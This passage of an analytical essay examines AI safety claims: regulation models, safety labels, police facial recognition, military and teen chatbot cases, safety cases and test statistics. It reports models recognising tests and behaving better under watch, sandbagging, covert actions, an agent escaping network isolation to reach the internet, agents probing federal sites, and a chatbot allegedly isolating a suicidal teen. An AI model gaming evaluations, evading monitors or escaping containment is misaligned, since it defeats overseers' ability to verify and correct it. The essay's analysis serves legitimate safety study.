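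With these numbers, a standard just above 0.375 causes a larger loss, reducing the product's safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where the companies share the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist will make the product less safe. In their own example, the companies can renegotiate the split, but safety still falls to 0.49 and the general developer takes all the profit.

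Safety standards for both the general developer and the specialist can raise safety and profits together. The companies cannot achieve this through a voluntary agreement, because if the general developer raised its safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The general developer's profit would then fall to 0.125, less than it would earn with no agreement. A binding rule solves this problem by forcing both companies to meet their commitments. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation other than fear of catastrophe or a wish to hurt competitors.

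A standard can backfire only if it is weak, meaning that it requires less safety than the companies would have reached without it. A standard for the specialist at or above that level cannot make the product less safe, so the result does not support the view that downstream regulation is harmful in general.

The result also depends on some strong assumptions:

- Safety is a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly.
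- Every company that stays in the market obeys the standard.
- The specialist can make up for whatever the general developer leaves undone.
- The general developer moves first and can predict how the specialist will respond.
- Customers pay more for safer products.

The last assumption is doubtful for structural harm. Employers pay for hiring software, but rejected applicants suffer when it is unfair, so vendors may earn little from making it fairer. If companies would have done almost nothing about a harm anyway, a weak standard cannot make them do much less. A weak standard is more likely to backfire for faults that customers already pay to avoid, such as security holes.

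The third assumption often fails too, since a small vendor usually cannot retrain someone else's AI model. A standard that applies only to the vendor might then drive it out of business or lead it to hide the fault, and the theoretical model includes neither possibility.

Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. In 49,686 simulated games with different standards and revenue splits, they again found that weak standards for the specialist could backfire, and that moderate standards for both companies could benefit everyone. The simulations show that the result does not depend on one set of numbers, but they are not evidence about real companies, and nobody has measured the effect in an actual AI market.

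Even so, the model helps answer Arthur Mensch's argument that duties should fall on applications instead of AI models. On discrimination, the EU has come close to what Mensch wanted, since its firm duties will fall on vendors of hiring tools. If the eventual standards require less of vendors than the market already provides, developers of general-purpose models could leave more of the work of preventing discrimination to companies less able to do it.

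Laufer and colleagues do not model lawsuits, but the same formulas suggest what a liability shield might do. Suppose that a fifth of what companies gain from safety comes from avoiding lawsuits. A shield that removes this gain reduces r from 1 to 0.8, and the safety of an unregulated product falls from 0.5 to 0.4. To prevent that loss, legislators would have to limit the shield to companies that meet a standard of at least 0.5, the level of safety without the shield.

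## Disputed deployments defended as safe

A safety label can help a company earlier than a liability shield does, by persuading people to use or tolerate a system before anything has gone wrong. Experiments on whether labels have this effect have produced conflicting results.

### Do labels change what people do?

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI tool to choose whom to interview. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised their stated intention to use such tools by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points, and a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The third experiment, with 846 people from a sample meant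 to represent the British population, gave some of them a music recommender instead of the hiring tool. The label's effect fell to about half a point and did not differ significantly between the two products.

The third result deserves the most weight, because the researchers recruited the first two samples through social media and personal messages. But they told the comparison group that its system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap may be distrust of a product that lacks one. MyJob was fictional, so the label could not reflect a real difference in quality. Participants trusted the tool more with the longer label, although it gave no information about how well the tool met the seven requirements.

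Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* that a certificate or mathematical proof had almost no effect on how much money people would entrust to an automated adviser. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it the adviser should invest. One group was given an adviser with no quality mark, another an adviser certified by TÜV, an agency that Germans know for inspecting cars, and a third an adviser with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. The groups chose to invest about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 on average, differences small enough to be chance. Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust in the adviser. Learning whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more.

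The wording of the labels may explain why the two teams disagree. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Participants in the third MyJob experiment read that a panel of experts had checked the system against set criteria, with no such warning. If the wording explains the difference, a label persuades fewer people when its limits are stated, but this is only a guess because the studies also differed in country and product. The issuer matters too. In *In seal we trust?* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that AI seals generally had no effect on trust, but that people trusted a system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal.

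Warnings also seem weak. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Telling them about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

So labels sometimes change what people think of a system, but there is less evidence that they change what people do, and none of these experiments observed real customers. In many disputed deployments, the people at risk don't choose the system. Job applicants have no say in the software an employer uses, nor do pedestrians in what the police use. In these cases, a safety label matters only if it persuades the officials, judges or managers who decide.

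### How AI companies describe safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied what companies tell this wider audience. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company. Of these 75 documents, collected by July 2025, 38 were updates on policies and safety measures, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces and nine were help or research pages. They used critical discourse analysis, in which researchers code passages by theme and examine how the wording assigns authority and blame.

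They found that the companies spread responsibility among developers, who promise to test their models, users, who are supposed to follow the rules and report problems, and governments, which are supposed to set standards. The companies wrote much less about who must answer for harm once it has happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". All three companies presented safety as a process that continues after release, because nobody can foresee every use before then.

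De and colleagues regard this last idea, that a company cannot find every fault before release, as a way to excuse failures in advance. But the idea is true, and a company that promised otherwise would be misleading people more seriously. The objection should be to the conclusion drawn from it, because a company that needs the public's help to discover faults has a stronger duty to say who will compensate the people those faults harm.

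The study is limited because De and colleagues chose documents by search ranking, and one researcher coded most of them. They also did not compare the companies' statements with their conduct, so the study can show how companies want to be seen but not whether their safety work is real.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

When the British government announced ten more facial recognition vans in August 2025, the Home Office said independent tests had found the software accurate and free of bias at the settings police use. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software scores each comparison for similarity, and the police set the minimum score that triggers an alert.

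The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested facial recognition software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and published the results in 2023. About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds. At a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity at that threshold. At lower thresholds, the software falsely flagged a disproportionate number of Black people. At 0.64 or above, it produced no false alerts.

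This was a serious test, but zero false alerts cannot show that errors affect every group equally, because there are no errors to compare. The laboratory also did not assess whom the police put on watchlists or where they park the vans. If police send the vans mainly to neighbourhoods with many Black residents, those residents will face more scans and stops even if the software makes no errors, a structural harm that an accuracy test cannot detect.

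The 2023 study also covered only one of the systems that police use. Forces use different software to search the Police National Database and identify suspects from CCTV and other images after a crime. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's test of that software. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

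According to *The Guardian*, police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They raised the threshold to reduce it, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, so the chiefs reversed the decision and accepted the bias the laboratory had found.

False matches have already harmed people. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime, after live facial recognition misidentified him. They held him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints. *The Guardian* also reported that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes and held him for almost ten hours. A search of stored images had suggested him as a match, and officers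 who compared the pictures had agreed.

The Met replies that an alert is only a prompt and that an officer decides whether to stop someone. It can also cite its results from the year to September 2025, when its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and led to 962 arrests. The force counted ten of the 2,077 alerts as false. The false-alert rate the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.6 would have produced about 500, so the Met's stricter setting seems to work much better.

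Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The Met said the numbers were too small to be statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, which the Met could at least estimate. If half were Black and everyone was equally likely to be falsely flagged, the chance of eight or more Black people among the ten would be about 5%. If only three in ten were Black, it would be about 0.2%. Ten cases are too few to show why the imbalance arose, since either faulty software or a watchlist with many Black faces could have caused it.

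The safety label made this deployment easier but did not cause it, since the Met began using live facial recognition operationally in 2020, three years before the study. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. Police therefore needed evidence on bias to keep using the technology, and the laboratory provided it. The court had also objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the technology, which no laboratory test could resolve.

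### General-purpose models in the military

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a status usually meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

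OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It cited these safeguards:

- The model would run only in the cloud, not on a drone or other weapon.
- OpenAI would keep control of its own safety software.
- OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved.
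- The contract would limit surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The contract's limit on autonomous weapons, as OpenAI published it, applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. That policy calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting them. After further criticism, the two sides added a clause against deliberately using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

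These safeguards control who can use the model and for what. OpenAI's announcement included no test results for a military task, such as how often the model picks out the wrong building. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but its public statement included no error rate either. A model that runs in the cloud, rather than on the weapon itself, can still help choose targets. If it proposed 1,000 targets and 1% were wrong, the officers who approve strikes would receive ten wrong targets, and civilians' safety would depend on whether those officers had time to notice the mistakes.

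Harm is hard to document in this case because the evidence is classified. News organisations reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. Those reports do not show that an error by the model killed anyone. The Pentagon replied to its critics that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars within the law. The second point is a good one, but it makes the government responsible for showing that a system is reliable enough, and the government keeps most of the relevant evidence secret.

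#### Khlaaf and Myers West's argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that the word "safety" has made such deployments easier. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which they wrote before the 2026 dispute, start from the nuclear industry:

1. Society decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. Engineers measure the risks, but in a democracy they do not decide what is acceptable.
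2. That decision produces a threshold. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed.
3. Engineers write a safety case to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below the threshold.
4. AI companies use the same vocabulary without a threshold that anyone outside the company has set. They test a model's general capabilities, or whether it follows its developer's intentions, and call the result a safety assessment.
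5. Officials who hear familiar words may then approve a system that would fail a traditional assessment. The supposed arms race with China gives them another reason to hurry.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels as an example of the older approach. Engineers use these levels to rate a protective system by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level, it may fail up to once in ten times, and at the highest, no more than once in 10,000. They contrast this with proposed claims that an AI model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and do not define catastrophe.

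They are right about the missing thresholds, and OpenAI has since conceded part of the point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This weakens the charge, at least against OpenAI, that companies use the term to suggest they already meet those standards.

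The older thresholds are not always as strict as they sound. If everyone in the United States were exposed to risk at Starr's upper limit, about 34,000 people would die each year. Such a number is useful because the public can see it and argue about it. It may also be impossible to calculate a reliable one for a language model, because its errors depend on what people ask it, whereas a valve does the same job every time. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that nobody should use a system to select targets if nobody can estimate how often it fails, which a military planner would find hard to answer.

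Their argument is weaker on two other points. They treat the danger of models acting on their own as speculative, but OpenAI's Hugging Face incident has since shown that it is real. They also say that safety language helps armed forces adopt AI faster, but in the 2026 dispute it hindered adoption. The Pentagon, which did not need assurance that Claude was safe, wanted Anthropic's restrictions removed and punished the company for keeping them.

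So the safety label accompanied the Pentagon's decision to use general-purpose models but did not cause it. The label probably made it easier for OpenAI to supply them, since the company had employees and customers to reassure, although the speed of the deal suggests that OpenAI would have gone ahead with weaker assurances. Anthropic refused two uses because of a safety commitment, but that commitment had not stopped it from supplying the military with a model for many other uses.

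### Chatbots and minors

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. When it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model had safety "built-in by design". Character.AI, whose companion app lets users talk to invented characters, said its goal was to be both engaging and safe.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for four dangers in its safety framework: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. It rated none of them above medium. More than 70 outside experts also looked for problems such as bias and misinformation.

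None of the four scores measured what might happen to a lonely teenager over months of conversation. OpenAI knew of the possibility, because its safety report on the model, published that August, discussed users becoming emotionally reliant on it and called for more study. A year later the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in longer ones. A test made up of single questions would miss that fault.

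Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In a lawsuit that August, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software detected the danger, flagging 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened and the conversations continued. They also alleged that the company had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to beat a competitor. These are one side's claims, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

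OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court that he had thought about suicide long before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around safeguards and using it without a parent's consent. The first two points are relevant to what caused his death, but the third is a poor defence of a product open to 13-year-olds, because teenagers in distress are likely to ignore terms of use.

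The company also added parental controls in September 2025. The next month, it said a newer model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Most of them are presumably adults. If a chatbot handled 1% of those conversations badly, about 12,000 people a week would be affected.

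Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. The parties settled the case in January 2026. Character.AI had called its product safe for teenagers, but by then lawsuits and public pressure had led it to stop letting under-18s use the main feature, open-ended conversations with its characters.

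The safety label mostly accompanied these deployments rather than causing them. Teenagers took up ChatGPT because it was free and did their homework, and few of them probably read the safety report on GPT-4o. The experiments on labels suggest that assurances may have made parents and schools more willing to allow it, but the court filings do not show this. The clearer failure is that OpenAI's headline safety scores covered weapons and hacking, while the harm that families sued over came from ordinary conversation.

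### When safety commitments stopped something

Safety language can give companies a reason to halt work as well as help them release products. OpenAI halted its own work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed on 20 July that the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company used the failures to design new tests.

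After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted each run once it had been secured. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. On 7 August, the company had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, which triggered stricter controls.

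If OpenAI had wanted only to appear safe, it could have chosen cheaper controls than these. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

The September pause is even better evidence because a written safety argument led directly to it. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run once that assumption proved false. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use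 for its most capable models until 1 October, by which time it had fixed the gap and retested the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the tighter containment that followed.

Outside pressure probably played a part too. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Politicians and technical experts were already calling for a slowdown, though President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". It is impossible to separate the effect of the safety case from that of the bad publicity, but without the safety case OpenAI could more easily have treated the breach as an ordinary bug.

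The pauses were also limited because OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising its safety framework during the same period, just as its models approached the highest thresholds. OpenAI says the revision will make the framework stricter, but a company that can revise its commitments when they start to constrain it can also weaken them.

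Competitors did not have to follow OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In the same month, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for pausing and Anthropic gave it as a reason to continue. Each may have been right about its own models, but outsiders had little means of checking.

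All of these pauses concerned models that might attack computers or escape control. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They would not flag a model that ranked job applicants unfairly, because it would do none of those things.

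## What a safety claim must show

A safety claim states that a given system, in a given use, keeps a given harm below a given level, and other people can try to find out whether that is true. This makes it more useful than just calling a model "safe", which doesn't tell people whether its developer checked for hacking, unfair hiring or neither. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't generally make claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify.

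### Eight things to name

Anyone making a safety claim should first specify the harm and how severe it must be to count. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in that argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had to choose a definition before they could review it. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

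A safety claim must show who is exposed to the harm, because an average can hide what happens to a small group. A single error rate for the British police's database searches would have hidden the gap between 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people.

An AI system includes more than its model. A chatbot that can only write text becomes a different system when its owner lets it send emails, and a new version may behave differently from the one the company tested. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts they are responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they cannot control. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

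Engineers also state the setting in which they expect the system to be safe. A robotaxi's record in sunny Phoenix is poor evidence that it can drive safely in Chicago snow. DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Gmail. The setting should include an end date, because the model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities, and developers keep working to improve some of them.

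Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One error in 10,000 would be excellent for software that recommends songs but terrible for software that sets insulin doses. A safety claim also needs a comparison. A chatbot that gives medical advice may be worse than a doctor but better than the web search its users would have done instead, and a company that compares it with only one of these should explain why.

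A company that makes a safety claim should list related harms it did not examine, since people may assume it checked them. For example, a vendor that tested a hiring tool for bias by sex and race should say it did not test for bias by age or disability.

That leaves the evidence, which needs more explanation because a long run of clean tests proves less than it seems to.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

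*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on a personal website, imagines a charity whose AI agent can read donors' records and send emails. The charity tells the agent to keep donors' details confidential, runs 10,000 tests and sees no leak. Its staff might then make any of these claims:

- We saw no leak in 10,000 tests.
- The agent passed our evaluation.
- The agent will not leak donors' details in real use.
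- The agent cannot leak donors' details.

The tests support the claims about what staff saw and whether the agent passed. They support a prediction about real use only if they resemble real use. No number of tests can show that a leak is impossible, but the charity could make leaks impossible by removing the agent's access to the records.

Statistics can at least limit how often the agent is likely to fail. If it fails with probability p each time, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

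(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates the answer is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the system fails no more than once a day, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

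The true failure rate may be far below the bound, so nobody should accuse a company with 3,000 clean tests of causing 1,000 failures a day, but the company cannot use those tests to rule out that many failures.

The same arithmetic makes rare disasters very hard to test for. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars more than 12 years, running day and night.

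Tests that depend on one another prove less. Suppose that the 3,000 tests are really 100 questions, each reworded 30 times. If the system always treats the rewordings alike, testers have learned only 100 things, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. If the rewordings agree only partly, statisticians can estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of rewordings of each question and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 194 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.5%. Barrett and colleagues made this criticism of DeepMind, whose tests of its model's ability to act by stealth were less independent than their number suggested.

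Unrepresentative tests are worse, because no formula can correct for situations that nobody tested. Suppose a chatbot never fails in short exchanges but fails in 5% of long conversations, which make up 1% of its use. Testers who try only short exchanges will never see a failure, however many tests they run, but at a million conversations a day, the chatbot would fail in 500 of them.

### Models that recognise a test

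These calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars' software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

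A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and there is some evidence that this happens. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output sometimes mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. The same year, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the model behaved better when it identified the situation as a test, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

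Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Cotra wrote that September that it is hard to know whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous have a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind did not prove its absence.

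Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using material from real work. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI replays records of its staff's programming sessions to see how a new model tends to behave. This is a sensible improvement, but a model could still notice that its actions in a replay have no effect.

### Claim, argument and evidence

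A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965 and that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

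The charity with the donor agent could write a small safety case like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, version 3 of the agent will send a donor's details to the wrong person in no more than one email in 10,000. |
| Argument | A leak requires two failures. The agent has to put the details in an email to the wrong person, and a filter has to let the email through. |
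| Evidence about the agent | It wrote 3,000 realistic emails without a leak, so its failure rate is at most 0.1%. |
| Evidence about the filter | Staff planted donors' details in 30 emails and the filter stopped them all, so it misses at most 10%. |
| Conclusion | 0.1% × 10% = 0.01%, or one email in 10,000. |

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the agent tends to leak details inside attached spreadsheets, which the filter cannot read. The filter could then miss every leak, and the bound would go back to 0.1%, ten times the rate in the claim. Both sets of test results look good, so a manager who saw only those would have no reason to worry. A reviewer who read the argument could ask about attachments, and the charity could then test or block them.

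Feakins and colleagues found that an AI safety case template supported the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence was enough, so readers had no argument to question. They also object that AI developers mostly write safety cases about tests done shortly before release, whereas engineers in other industries start during design. Those engineers judge an aircraft safe based on the decisions they made throughout its development, as well as on test results.

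#### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It then introduced safety cases in the system it described on 18 November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence is not good enough, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

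OpenAI's safety argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on keeping the model in a closed environment and watching what it does. Once staff can use the model with access to the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI relies more on filters, monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

The September breach shows why a safety case needs numbers for these defences. OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours. A safety case that assumed monitoring would catch a breach would have been correct but offered little reassurance. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though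 a person or an automatic system still has to trigger the halt.

OpenAI's safety group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. So the company writes and approves its own safety cases, except where it brings in outside testers or auditors.

#### Looking for support instead of refutation

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they search harder for evidence of safety than for reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety".

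Barrett and colleagues tried the opposite approach on DeepMind's safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. DeepMind had argued as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from causing severe harm.
2. A scheming model under similar oversight would therefore need the stealth of a top human, as well as an understanding of its own situation.
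3. DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.
4. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The reviewers looked for cases of great damage caused without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, but a scheming model with the same access could do similar damage on purpose before anyone reacted. The CrowdStrike example is a good objection to DeepMind's first step, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

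They concluded that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use. They judged the document by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it, because outsiders could not otherwise have found these faults. They propose that reviewers write "counter-cases", arguments that the system is unsafe, which the developer then has to answer.

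In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that better reviewing would be enough. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover prefers immediate limits on AI development but concedes that risk assessment should inform how fast companies proceed.

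OpenAI's September pause does not settle the question, because the company was still working towards full safety cases then. It stopped after an agent got past its network isolation, a failure that a monitor could detect. An assumption that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to disprove. A safety case is therefore most useful when the developer states in advance which observations would make it withdraw the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend this, and a developer could do it without waiting for better science.

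### Did safety improve, or only capability?

Companies often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A model can get a better "safety" score just because it is better at answering questions. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in a paper that is also called *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
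2. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 means no relationship and −1 means that the order is reversed.

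The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another test of general ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What a higher score is supposed to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
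| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked the models' capability. But the more capable models tested were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and contained more information that could help someone make a weapon.

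Small choices in measurement can change the result completely. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is lower for better models and combines two things:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

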